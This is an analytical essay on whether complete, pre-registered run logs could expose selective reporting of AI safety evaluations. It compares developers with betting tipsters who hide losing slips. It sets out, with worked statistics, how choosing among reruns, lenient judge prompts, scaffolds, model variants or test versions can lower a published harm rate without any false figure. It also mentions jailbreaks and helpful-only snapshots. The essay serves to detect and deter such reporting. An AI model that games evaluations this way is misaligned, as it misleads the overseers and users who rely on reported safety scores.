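# Can complete, pre-registered run logs expose selective reporting of AI safety evaluations? The comparison with betting tipsters

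## Selective reporting and what a complete record must contain

Selective reporting is the practice of publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. It can happen wherever the people who produce results also choose which ones the public sees. For example, many betting tipsters, who recommend bets to followers on social media, post their winning slips but not their losing ones. In *The Statistical Profitability of Social Media Sports Betting Influencers*, Makinde, Onasanya and Adelakun (2026) avoided this problem for three Nigerian tipsters by using links the tipsters had posted before the matches began.

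AI developers are in a similar position. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and they publish a table of scores with the release. Readers can't tell from the table which other tests the developer ran, on which other versions of the model, or what the results were. One possible remedy is a complete log of the tests, with the plan for them registered in advance. How much such a log could expose depends on what a test consists of and how its results are published.

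### From a single test to a published figure

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, or will do it when asked. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, including its safety evaluation results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a simple example. Anthropic sent the model requests that were harmful or clearly broke the company's usage policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless response rate, which is the share of responses that did not help with the harm, was 94.67%, so about one response in nineteen failed.

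That figure is for the bare model, which programmers reach through a separate interface and which has no system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation). On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, the same model ran with a near-final version of the product's system prompt, and the rate was 99.53%, or about one failure in 210. Anthropic printed both figures side by side. If it had printed only the higher one, that figure would have been accurate, but a programmer building on the bare model would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of eleven.

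The system prompt is part of the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a model during a test. In a chat test the scaffold may be only a page of instructions, but it is much larger for an agent, which works through a task in many steps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that conflicts between the scaffold's layers of instructions can by themselves lower an agent's score. The score also depends on the judge, which is the person, program or model that scores each output. Anthropic describes its grading on the harmful-request test as deliberately conservative. Many of the failures were responses that discouraged drug use but went into procedural detail, and a more lenient judge would have produced a higher pass rate from the same text.

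An evaluation run is one execution of a test on one model version with fixed settings, whether or not it finishes or is published. Changing the system prompt or the judge makes a new run. Repeating the test with the same settings does too, because models answer with some randomness and the score varies slightly each time. Anthropic settled on eight runs per model to narrow the error bars on one of its cybersecurity tests, in which an automated attacker tries to get past the model's safeguards.

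### Many variants behind one number

"The model" can refer to any of several variants. Developers save checkpoints, or snapshots, during training and make copies with different fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Each of these is a model variant, as is the version they eventually sell. Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. For several tests related to biological weapons, it specified that it had used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the trained-in safeguards. This was reasonable because a model that refuses a question scores as badly as one that cannot answer it, so refusals can hide a dangerous ability.

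Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that readers need test results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could get by stealing the model or jailbreaking it (tricking it past its refusals), and tests with safeguards measure whether the refusals hold. A developer can make a dangerous model look harmless by publishing only the results with safeguards. Readers can't judge whether the safeguards work if it publishes only the results without them.

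Suppose a developer tests four checkpoints, each with and without safeguards and under two system prompts, and repeats every combination eight times. That is 128 runs, but the system card may contain only one number. Readers cannot tell from the card whether that number is the average of eight repeats on the final checkpoint, as the developer planned from the start, or the best of the sixteen combinations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger. They note that companies have already tried multiple variants to do well on tests of general ability (private testing on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena is the best-known case), and warn that the same might happen with safety.

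Developers also change their tests. Anthropic recently updated a virology test that includes images. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new version and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55, while on the old version Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic reports both pairs of scores and attaches no importance to the difference, which seems fair for gaps this small, but a developer that wanted to rank one model above the other could have chosen the version that did so. Readers can't solve this problem by comparing old system cards either. The comparable measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate" on hard cases from real conversations, and OpenAI warns there that its policies, graders and datasets change over time and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

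Outside testers also face such choices. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One set included answers from an older model that replaced Fable 5 on some requests. The other counted every refusal as a failure.

### Why a developer might want a score high, or low

High scores on tests of coding, mathematics or science help to sell an AI model. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a formal model in which a firm gains from steering benchmarks towards its own strengths once scores affect market access, regulation or reputation, and gains more as the stakes rise.

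On tests of dangerous ability or harmful compliance, developers have the opposite incentive, to report low scores. A low score reassures customers and regulators and spares the developer the work of adding safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy calls for real-time filters, access controls, a bug bounty programme and protection against model theft if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity ability under the company's own framework. The company then needed safeguards even for internal use, and it paused internal work that did not yet comply.

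A developer can be under pressure to both overstate and understate the same skill. Anthropic reports in the capabilities chapter of its card that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks, and in an earlier chapter it tests the model's knowledge of virology as a danger. A company that wanted to look good could try harder to get the model's best performance for the capabilities chapter than for the danger tests, without reporting any false figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the underlying conflict of interest, in which developers compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release.

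Some evidence is consistent with selective reporting. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting was weak in areas where bad findings could cause reputational or regulatory trouble. But the researchers also heard that meaningful tests and staff to run them were lacking, so the gaps are probably not all strategic. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers may disclose selectively, treats this as a general weakness of self-reporting, and suggests limiting it through outside audits and checks by hosting platforms.

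Having an incentive doesn't prove that either company acted on it, and both published results they would presumably have preferred not to see. Anthropic reported 94.67%, down from 97.09% for the earlier Mythos 5, and mentioned the decline in its summary. It also reported 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where it treats anything above 0.80 as notable. OpenAI put the Critical rating at the top of its card. These disclosures deserve some credit, but a publisher that shows some bad results may still be holding back worse ones.

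Tipsters publicise some of their losses too. Houghton and Moss, in a 2023 study that Makinde and colleagues cite, found that only about 20% of the "expert" picks on Twitter won. Affiliates, whom bookmakers pay for bringing in customers, publicised about 20% of their wins and under 2% of their losses. At those rates, 1,000 picks would produce 40 publicised wins out of 200 and at most 16 publicised losses out of 800. A follower who relied on the publicised results would see a win rate of at least 71%, when the true rate is 20%. Attributing the 71% to the tipster's skill would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group from the cases that remain visible.

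### Withheld, invented and mistaken results

In selective reporting, unlike fabrication, every published figure may be true. McCaslin and colleagues list corporate scandals of both kinds. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data and testing of its diesel cars, so its numbers were false. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, which is closer to selective reporting. An auditor who repeats a published test will usually catch an invented score but will often confirm a selected one, at least if the developer chose among variants or settings and not just among repeat runs of the same setup.

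Honest error is different from selective reporting. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's values on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, after finding a misconfiguration, and recorded the change in a public change log. Errors can also make a model look worse than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in the benchmark HCAST that understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. But a developer that looks for bugs only after disappointing scores will correct real mistakes and still end up with a flattering set of results. An outsider can spot that pattern only if the developer keeps the faulty runs on record, along with its reason for setting each one aside.

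Cases in which a developer publishes no safety results are the hardest to classify. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, relays a Reuters report on a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The count covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested those models privately or not at all. Withholding results is selective only if the results were the reason for withholding them, and outsiders cannot determine the reason from the lack of disclosure.

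### What the record has to contain

A run log is a record of every evaluation run, with its model version, settings, outputs and scores. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a good entry for an agent test would include the task, the scaffold and any system prompt. It would also include each step of the execution, with tool calls and error messages, followed by the outputs and the judge's instructions and decision. If an entry gives only a pass or a fail, a reader cannot tell whether the agent solved the problem or found the answer online.

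A log can have detailed entries and still be incomplete, and reporting standards have the same limit. McCaslin and colleagues set 28 criteria, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the grading method, but these apply to the evaluations a developer chose to report. A report could meet every criterion for every test it includes and omit another test altogether. A complete log would have to include runs that crashed or were stopped halfway, and runs on checkpoints that the company later abandoned.

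Pre-registration partly settles what the log must contain. Before anyone knows the results, the developer records, with a timestamp, what it will run, measure and report. In a worked example from McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score would call for further testing. After scoring 63%, the developer cannot then claim that the threshold was 70%. But the plan constrains only what it specifies. If it names the test and the threshold but not the checkpoint or the number of runs, the developer can still try five checkpoints and report only one that scored below 60%.

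A log's integrity is easy to confuse with its completeness. A log has integrity if nobody has changed or removed an entry since it was written, and it is complete if it contains everything that should have been recorded. A tipster could keep a betting diary in permanent ink, with numbered pages, and leave out every bet placed on a bad day. The diary would have perfect integrity but be worthless as a record of the tipster's results.

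A betting tipster's log can be checked against the settlement record, the bookmaker's own entry of a bet's stake, odds and payout. This is an independent record, meaning an account of the same events written by someone outside the audited party's control. Safety evaluations have no obvious equivalent. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house, and when a company tests its own model on its own machines, the run may leave no record with anyone else.

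Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies rarely put their safety claims in a standard form that outsiders could prove right or wrong. For evaluation results, such a claim might state how many times the company ran a test, on which variants and with which settings, and list all the scores. A single unfavourable run that appears in the log but not in the published table would refute the claim. Confirming it would require knowing about runs that may never have been logged. Could an outsider with the log detect that a developer had withheld unfavourable runs, and could the log ever establish that it had withheld none?

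## How researchers rebuilt the betting records of three tipsters

Tipsters don't publish run logs, but in April 2026 Makinde and colleagues put together something close to one for three of them, using the tipsters' own Telegram posts and the bookmaker's page for each bet. The tipsters, who post as @mrbanks, @louiedi13 and @bossolamilekan1, had the largest followings among Nigerian influencers who often promote slips from Stake.com, an online bookmaker. Together they had about 4.7 million followers on X and Telegram, with anyone who follows on both counted twice.

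### From Telegram posts to settled bets

Between August and October 2025, the researchers downloaded the full message history of each tipster's channel on Telegram, a messaging service where anyone can open a public channel and broadcast to its subscribers. They searched the messages for words such as "stake" and "bet" and kept the ones that contained a direct link to a bet. The search probably missed few Stake.com links, since they all contain the word "stake". This method left out tips posted only as text or as a picture, which had no link to check.

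Next they discarded every tip posted after the event began, because a tipster who waits until full time can post only winning slips. They don't explain how they compared posting times with kick-off times.

The researchers then opened each remaining link. On Stake.com, anyone with the link can see the bet's settlement record, which shows the stake, the odds and the payout. The researchers copied these figures from the record rather than from the tipster's post. Most bookmakers in Nigeria hide these details behind booking codes, so an outsider would have to place the bet to learn how it ended. For each bet, the researchers also noted the Telegram message number, the tipster, the link and the date of the post.

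The bets were in US dollars, Canadian dollars and Nigerian naira, so the researchers converted them all to US dollars at fixed rates from August 2025. They acknowledge that the naira's volatility distorts the dollar totals but consider the percentage returns sound. The percentages are sound for any single bet and for results at equal stakes, but in a pooled total the exchange rate affects how much each naira bet counts.

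The researchers also dropped 21 entries with odds of 1.00 or less, which were voided matches, cancelled events and partial refunds. That left 5,467 bets from 25 July 2023 to 24 August 2025, with about $4.8 million staked. A bet counted as a win only if it paid out more than the stake, so a bet the tipster cashed out early at a loss counted as a failure.

### What the slips won and lost

By that definition, 568 of the 5,467 bets won, or 10.39%. The average stake was $877.15 and the average payout was $655.72, so the bets lost 25.24% of the money staked, or about $1.2 million. At least half of the bets paid nothing.

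| Tipster | Bets | Total staked | Average stake | Bets won | Loss on money staked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| @mrbanks | 3,677 | $4.31 million | about $1,170 | 6% | 26.60% |
| @louiedi13 | 1,178 | $0.32 million | about $270 | 10% | 20.75% |
| @bossolamilekan1 | 612 | $0.16 million | about $260 | 24% | 9.30% |

About 90% of the money was on @mrbanks's slips, so the pooled loss is mostly that one account's result. Makinde and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the tipsters (p = 0.12) and conclude that following any of them leads to the same outcome. That conclusion is too strong, because a few very large payouts dominate the data and can easily cause a test to miss a real difference.

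The losses were much heavier on long shots. Decimal odds give the total payout per dollar staked, so a winning $1 bet at odds of 10 returns $10. Bets at odds below 10 made up about 27% of the sample and lost roughly 10% of the money staked. About half of the bets had odds between 10 and 100, and these also lost money. The remaining bets, at odds above 100, lost 74%.

Two of the published figures don't fit with the rest. Makinde and colleagues give the median odds as 265, but if about 77% of the bets had odds of 100 or less, the median can't be above 100, so either the median or the split into odds bands is wrong. The three tipsters' win rates of 6%, 10% and 24% imply about 485 wins in total, and at most 513 after allowing for rounding, but the reported total is 568. Neither problem affects the overall loss, which is calculated from the total stakes and payouts, and those agree with each other,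 but the results by odds band are less reliable.

The headline loss is also too imprecise to justify two decimal places. The largest payout was $224,976, about 6% of the slips' total return. If that bet had lost, the pooled loss would have been about 30%.

The bookmaker's margin could explain most of the loss of a quarter. Makinde and colleagues put Stake.com's average payout at 93.21% of the money wagered, close to the 92.95% average for the eight bookmakers they compared. Someone betting at random on single matches should therefore lose about 7%. Many of the tipsters' long shots were accumulators, which combine several selections in one bet and pay only if all of them win, so the margin applies to every selection. With four selections the expected return falls to 0.9321⁴, or about 75%, and with seven it falls to about 61%. The researchers don't report how many selections the slips contained,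 but we would expect losses of this size if the tipsters picked accumulators no better or worse than chance.

### Why a follower would lose more than the tipster

A follower who put the same amount on every tip would have lost 38.27%, compared with 25.24% for the slips themselves. Depending on the tipster, the follower's loss would have been between 29% and 43%. The 38.27% and 25.24% figures are based on the same bets and outcomes. They differ because the 25.24% figure weights each bet by the money on it, so an $80,000 bet counts for far more than a $10 one.

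The gap means that the larger bets did better on average, probably because the tipsters staked more at shorter odds. For example, if a tipster puts $900 on short-odds bets that lose 10% and $100 on long shots that lose 74%, the tipster loses $164, or 16.4% of the total. A follower who splits $1,000 equally between the two loses $420, or 42%. So a tipster can recommend a long shot to a million people while risking very little on it.

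The researchers also tried three other ways of setting a follower's stakes. One made the stake inversely proportional to the odds, and another made it inversely proportional to their square root. The third set each stake to earn the same profit if the bet won. To win $100 under this system, a follower would stake $100 at odds of 2 but only about $1 at odds of 100. This system lost the least and equal stakes lost the most, as one would expect if long shots caused most of the losses. None of the four systems made a profit, because all three odds bands lost money and moving stakes between them could at best reduce the loss.

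### How a tipster can profit from losing bets

Many tipsters are affiliates, and Makinde and colleagues reproduce Stake.com's published formula for their commission on sports bets. It takes 3% of the amount that the referred customers wager, as the bookmaker's theoretical advantage, then halves it and multiplies the result by the commission rate, which is normally 10%:

commission = (0.03 × amount wagered ÷ 2) × 0.10 = 0.0015 × amount wagered

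The affiliate therefore receives 0.15% of everything those customers bet, or $1.50 for every $1,000, whether the bets win or lose. Good tips earn the affiliate more only if they lead people to bet more, and tips that only look successful can do that just as well.

Makinde and colleagues suggest that such commissions may explain much of the wealth the tipsters display, but they have no data on what Stake.com paid the tipsters. At the standard rate, covering a loss of $1.2 million would take about $800 million in wagers by referred customers. That is roughly $170 for each of the 4.7 million followers over two years, and many followers presumably never opened an account through a tipster's link. That much betting is possible, but so are other explanations, such as income from elsewhere or stakes that were not the tipster's own money.

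### How follow-up posts inflate a win rate

Makinde and colleagues did not measure how often their three tipsters publicised wins and losses. The best evidence on this comes from Britain. In *Assessing the bets advertised on Twitter by gambling operators and gambling affiliates* (2023), Houghton and Moss followed ten accounts for two weeks in September 2019. Five belonged to bookmakers, including Bet365 and William Hill, and five to affiliates such as FootyAccumulators. The lead researcher visited each account four times a day and recorded every bet it advertised, the odds, how often the account repeated the bet, whether the bet won and whether the account later commented on the result. Houghton published the data in *Advertised bets on social media by gambling operators and affiliates* (2022).

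The bookmakers and the affiliates each advertised about 140 different bets a day. A bettor who placed equal stakes on all of them would have lost about 12.5% with the affiliates and 20.5% with the bookmakers. The winning bets were mostly ones that paid little, with median odds of 2.63, compared with 7.00 for the losing bets. The median odds overall were close to 6, at which a bettor breaks even by winning one bet in six. Just under 20% of the bets won, which would have been profitable if they had all been at those odds.

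The researchers also simulated bettors who placed only some of the advertised bets, chosen at random, with 10,000 simulations for each number of bets. Of those who placed 14 bets, 30% finished with a profit, compared with 19% of those who placed 140. Quite a few followers will therefore make money over a short period and sincerely report success, which adds to the tipster's own survivorship bias.

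The affiliates' follow-up posts made that win rate look like 71% or so, and the same sum works for any account. If *p* is the true share of bets that win, *a* the share of wins that the account publicises and *b* the share of losses, the win rate that a follower sees is

*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The ratio of *a* to *b* matters, not how much the account posts overall. For the British affiliates, the ratio was about ten.

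The same ratio would make the Nigerian tipsters' win rate of 10.39% look like about 54%. The British bookmakers followed up less often but more selectively, reporting under 2% of their wins and none of their losses. Judged by those posts alone, their win rate would have been 100%.

For these rates, Houghton and Moss counted only direct comments on a bet's result, so they missed posts that celebrated or lamented a match without mentioning the tip. They covered ten accounts over two weeks and did not pre-register the study. The ratio could well be different for other accounts, but the visible record would be a fair guide only if the ratio were close to one.

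### Deleted posts, private bets and missing accounts

Makinde and colleagues' method removed a large source of survivorship bias, since the tipsters could not wait for the result before choosing which slips to post. They write that it allowed them to "completely bypass survivorship bias", but a tipster can still delete a slip after the match, and a history downloaded months later won't contain it.

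In a hoax at the 2014 World Cup, a Twitter account appeared to have predicted before the final that Germany would win 1–0 with a goal by Mario Götze in the second half of extra time. The account presented this as proof that FIFA, football's governing body, was corrupt. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) passed on an explanation of how to fake such a prediction. The hoaxer posts every plausible outcome from a locked account, deletes the wrong guesses after the match and then unlocks the account. The remaining tweets had genuine timestamps, but someone had taken a screenshot before the wrong guesses were deleted. StatsChat's *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* (2014) added that none of the predicted events was improbable on its own, and that a few dozen tweets on each of several accounts could easily include an impressive set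 of correct predictions.

Deletions leave more of a trace on Telegram than they did on Twitter, because Telegram numbers the messages in each channel consecutively from 1 and a researcher can count the missing numbers. *Message Deletion on Telegram*, a study of a German protest movement's channels and group chats, combined this count with repeated downloads, about one every 25 minutes, and recorded nearly 30,000 messages. Most of the deletions that the repeated downloads caught happened within 24 hours of posting. Channels had fewer deletions than group chats, but the share of messages deleted varied widely from one channel to another. Political activists and betting tipsters may well delete at different rates, but if tipsters are similarly quick, almost everything they meant to delete was gone by the time Makinde and colleagues made their download, up to two years after the posts.

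Makinde and colleagues could have estimated the extent of deletion, because they had the complete histories and recorded message numbers. But they report no count of the gaps, and they leave the "silent deletion" of losing predictions to future research. A count alone would not have shown how many losing predictions were deleted, because a gap might be a losing slip or a misspelled greeting. Some of the content may be recoverable. *Methods and Ethics of Reconstructing Deleted Messages on Telegram* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a conference talk by Kilian Bühling, who pointed out that when someone forwards a message to another channel, the copy survives the deletion of the original. Bühling's project used such copies to recover a small set of deleted messages, around 1–2%.

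Regular visits to the accounts, as in the British study, would have caught more posts, because a researcher who looks four times a day misses only those that vanish within a few hours. Watching the channels live and also downloading them in full at the end would show which slips had disappeared in between and whether they were mostly losers.

Informal evidence suggests that deleted slips would mostly be losers. In a ranking of Nigeria's most influential punters, Pulse Sports (2025) complained of influencers "who delete their losses faster than they post them". If the three tipsters did that, their true record is worse than the published one. If they deleted one losing slip for every ten that survive, for example, their loss at equal stakes would be about 44%, not 38%. Deletion could make the published loss too large only if the tipsters had mainly removed winners, which they had no obvious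 reason to do.

The incomplete record could still expose the tipsters because the gaps, if anything, made their results look better, and the surviving slips still showed heavy losses. If those slips had shown a profit of 25%, the researchers would have needed to find the missing posts to tell whether the tipsters were skilled or had deleted enough losing bets.

The rebuilt records also leave out bets that the tipsters never shared. A tipster might bet privately on different matches and do well, which would affect any estimate of the tipster's own wealth or skill. But a follower can copy only the shared bets, so the private ones don't change the 38.27% loss.

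The study also leaves out other tipsters, including smaller ones and those who sell subscriptions. The researchers picked the three accounts for their size. An account that has grown to a million followers has probably had more luck, or at least more visible luck, than one that people abandoned, so the choice probably favoured the tipsters. But a sample of three can't show whether any less famous tipster makes a profit.

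Whole channels can also disappear. In February 2026 @louiedi13 moved to a new channel, and the old one has since gone offline or become inaccessible. The old channel supplied 1,178 of the bets, more than a fifth of the sample. If the researchers had started downloading in the spring of 2026, they might have found none of those bets.

### Staged bets and "proofed" tips

A settled slip shows the stake and the result, but not whose money was staked. A bookmaker could in principle fund a promoter's public bets through the promoter's account, and the slips would look the same as if the promoter had used their own money.

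Paid promoters elsewhere have gone further by filming fake bets. *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Long, Ostroff and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,105 promotional videos by ten creators on TikTok. Polymarket is a prediction market, a site where people bet on events such as elections or the wording of a speech. In 778 of the videos, the creator appeared to place a bet. These bets totaled $1.9 million and were all on fake sites. Polymarket had built near-perfect copies of its website, paid creators to film simulated trades on them and told them to hide the payments. One copy had the address poiymarket.com, which looks like polymarket.com when the "i" is a capital.

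The reporters detected the fakes partly from small errors. On one copy of the site, the buttons read "YES" and "NIR", short for Northern Ireland, instead of "YES" and "NO". The reporters could also check the outcomes, because Polymarket's trades are recorded on a public blockchain. The project had begun as a data story about those trades, according to Indicator, a publication on digital investigations that interviewed two of the reporters. They built a database of real Polymarket bets and looked up what each staged bet would have paid. In 118 videos the creator seemed to win, for a total of almost $900,000. At least 69 of the bets would have lost. One college student celebrated winning $100,000 on a bet that President Trump would publicly say "McDonald's" in January. More than 50 real accounts had made that bet, and all lost.

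Even this investigation could review only videos that hadn't been deleted. An eleventh creator on the reporters' list deleted the videos before the reporters could review them, and another removed videos from an Instagram profile after the Journal got in touch. Polymarket responded that it planned a comprehensive audit of its active promotional content.

The method used in Nigeria would have caught a fake of this kind, because a staged slip has no page on the bookmaker's real site, but it would have missed a real bet placed with someone else's money. There is no public evidence that the three tipsters did this. In *Investigation on Polymarket confirms betting companies pay Influencers to post fake slips*, the news site Condia took the Journal's story as confirmation of what Nigerians had long suspected, but acknowledged that no conclusive evidence yet links betting companies to the country's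 tipsters.

When Makinde and colleagues write that the influencers themselves lost 25.24%, they assume the influencers staked their own money. The follower's loss depends only on the odds and on whether each bet won, so it is the more reliable figure, and it is also the one that matters to the public.

Tipsters have an older way to show that their records are genuine, called proofing, in which they send each tip to a third party before the event. In October 2017 the tipping service Isiris Racing Services advertised in the Racing Post, a British newspaper, that 50 of its 55 bets since April had succeeded, and that it had proofed all of them to the newspaper before racing. Lord Lipsey, a member of the commission that oversees starting prices, complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, which asked Isiris for its evidence.

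Isiris sent the regulator a spreadsheet of many more than 55 bets, sometimes with several on one line, and a significant number had lost. The regulator could not tell which 55 the advertisement meant and found no combination of bets from 6 April onwards that gave 50 wins out of 55. Isiris had said that the Racing Post would supply the proofing emails, but the regulator received only information about the audit of the newspaper's proofing system. The regulator upheld both complaints and told Isiris not to repeat such claims without adequate evidence.

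Proofing is a sound idea, and a complete set of those emails would have settled the question in an afternoon. Without them, readers could learn from the word "proofed" only that a check was supposed to exist. The strongest evidence against Isiris was its own spreadsheet, which included the losing bets that the advertisement had left out.

### Four features that made the audit work

Four features of the bets let Makinde and colleagues get further than the ASA did, without any cooperation from the tipsters they were auditing.

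A betting slip lists the selections and the odds, so the tipster fixed the claim before the match and could not reinterpret it afterwards. Isiris, by contrast, chose which bets to count among its 55 after it knew the results.

Tipsters also couldn't know the result of a match before recommending a bet on it. An AI developer can run safety evaluations privately, look at the scores and then announce only the tests that went well. Even an accurate timestamp on such an announcement would therefore prove much less than a timestamp on a bet.

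The bookmaker recorded the results, which protects against a tipster who lies. However, the Polymarket case shows that the company running the market may have its own reasons to make betting look profitable. Stake.com pays affiliates to attract customers, and it too would gain if tipsters looked successful. But its pages show losses of more than a million dollars on the tipsters' slips, so it seems unlikely to have falsified the results in their favour.

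Finally, each bet had a public link. The researchers could check all 5,467 bets individually without asking anyone's permission, and another team with the list of links could repeat the work for as long as the pages stay up. The record's main weakness is that outsiders can open only the bets whose links the tipsters posted and did not delete before they could be collected, while Stake.com presumably has records of every bet these accounts placed there.

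## How choosing among runs changes a safety score

A system card has no equivalent of the public links to the tipsters' bets. But if readers knew how many runs the developer had chosen from, they could estimate how much that choice had probably changed the score.

### The lowest of ten runs

Suppose a developer runs the same safety test N times on the same model. The scores scatter around a true average μ with standard deviation σ. Assume for now that they are independent and follow a normal distribution. The chance that one score falls below μ + xσ is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance that all N scores do is Φ(x)^N. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the highest score, whose average is

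expected highest score = μ + e(N) × σ, where e(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

and φ is the normal density. The normal curve is symmetrical, so the expected lowest score is μ − e(N) × σ.

The integral has no exact general formula, and people usually look up e(N) in a table. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.54 for 10 runs, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. A University of Washington table, which stops at 39 runs, matches it for 10 and 20. Extra runs soon add little. With 200 runs, e(N) is only 2.75, and a developer gets more than half of that from the first ten.

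*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers print a standard error next to every score. When each answer either passes or fails, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of prompts. For a model that fulfils 8% of harmful requests in a test of 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200), or about 1.9 percentage points.

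| Independent runs | e(N) | Average of the lowest score | Chance that at least one run scores 5% or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 8.0% | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0% | 51% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.4% | 76% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.7% | 97% |

The third column uses the normal approximation. Exact binomial values are 0.1 to 0.3 points higher, because a rate this close to zero has less room to fall than to rise. The last column is exact. A single run scores 5% or less about 7% of the time, so the chance that none of ten runs scores that low is 0.93^10, or a little under half.

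A developer who wants to publish 5% therefore has an even chance of getting that score in ten runs, without changing the model or falsifying anything. A larger test makes this harder. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.6 points, and the lowest of ten runs averages about 7.1%.

### Reruns on the same prompts

Those ten runs were independent because each used 200 new prompts. Developers usually rerun a test on the prompts they already have, so the scores vary less. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation. Prediction noise occurs because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and data noise occurs because another set of prompts might have been easier or harder. The two variances add up to the total variance, but reruns on fixed prompts show only the prediction noise.

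How much the score varies between reruns depends on the model. Suppose it always refuses 180 of the 200 prompts and fulfils each of the other 20 four times in five. Its average score is still 8%, but reruns now have a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, and the lowest of ten averages about 6.6%. If the model always fulfilled the same 16 prompts and refused the rest, every rerun would score exactly 8%, and the developer could not lower the score by choosing among them.

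The narrow scatter can also make the score look more precise than it is. In both examples, using 200 new prompts of the same kind would still move the score by about 1.9 points. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which needs wider error bars. Developers don't always report these wider error bars. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that OpenAI resampled the attempts at each problem for its GPT-5 system card and acknowledged that this can make the intervals too tight. Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

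### Choosing a lenient measuring method

A developer can often improve a safety score more by changing how it measures than by repeating the same test and picking the best run. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the answers under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version.

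The average of the twelve rates was about 26%. If the rates had differed only by chance across independent runs, the lowest would have been about 3.6 points below the average, but it was 13 points below. Much of this gap came from small differences in phrasing, since three versions of the instructions with the same structure and framing of the judge's role could produce rates 20 points apart. GPT-4.1's rate varied only between 3.2% and 5.2%. Zhang had no human labels to compare with the verdicts, so we can't tell from the study which instructions were most accurate, and a developer could defend using any of the twelve.

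The overall range probably overstates the problem for the most dangerous requests. Copyright cases made up a quarter of the test, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, enough to shift the total by about ten points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, which is still large relative to an average rate of 5.5%.

Messing found a different pattern on AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which three judge models rated 141 answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% on its own and another 12.4% through its interaction with the judge. Each of these two results comes from a single benchmark, and Messing cautions that the shares vary between applications, so they don't show whether the judge or the wording of the prompt matters more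 in general.

According to Messing, the formula for the lowest run still applies here if σ includes the variation from judges, prompts and settings. But adding test questions does not reduce this part of σ. With 2,000 test questions, a developer gains almost nothing by picking a lucky run but gains as much as before by picking a lenient judge.

The scaffold and the question format also affect the score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a pre-registered study of six models, found that one of three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Switching otherwise identical questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, which also changed the scoring method, typically moved the score by 5 to 20 points. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that such choices multiply. Twelve sets of judge instructions, three scaffolds and two question formats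 make 72 ways to score one model. The 72 scores would be correlated, so e(72) is only a rough guide to the lowest, but a developer that tried them all could expect some to look much better than the rest.

### Choosing a variant that really is safer

Developers also compare model variants, and they often should. If one checkpoint fulfils fewer harmful requests than another and is otherwise as good, releasing it makes the product safer.

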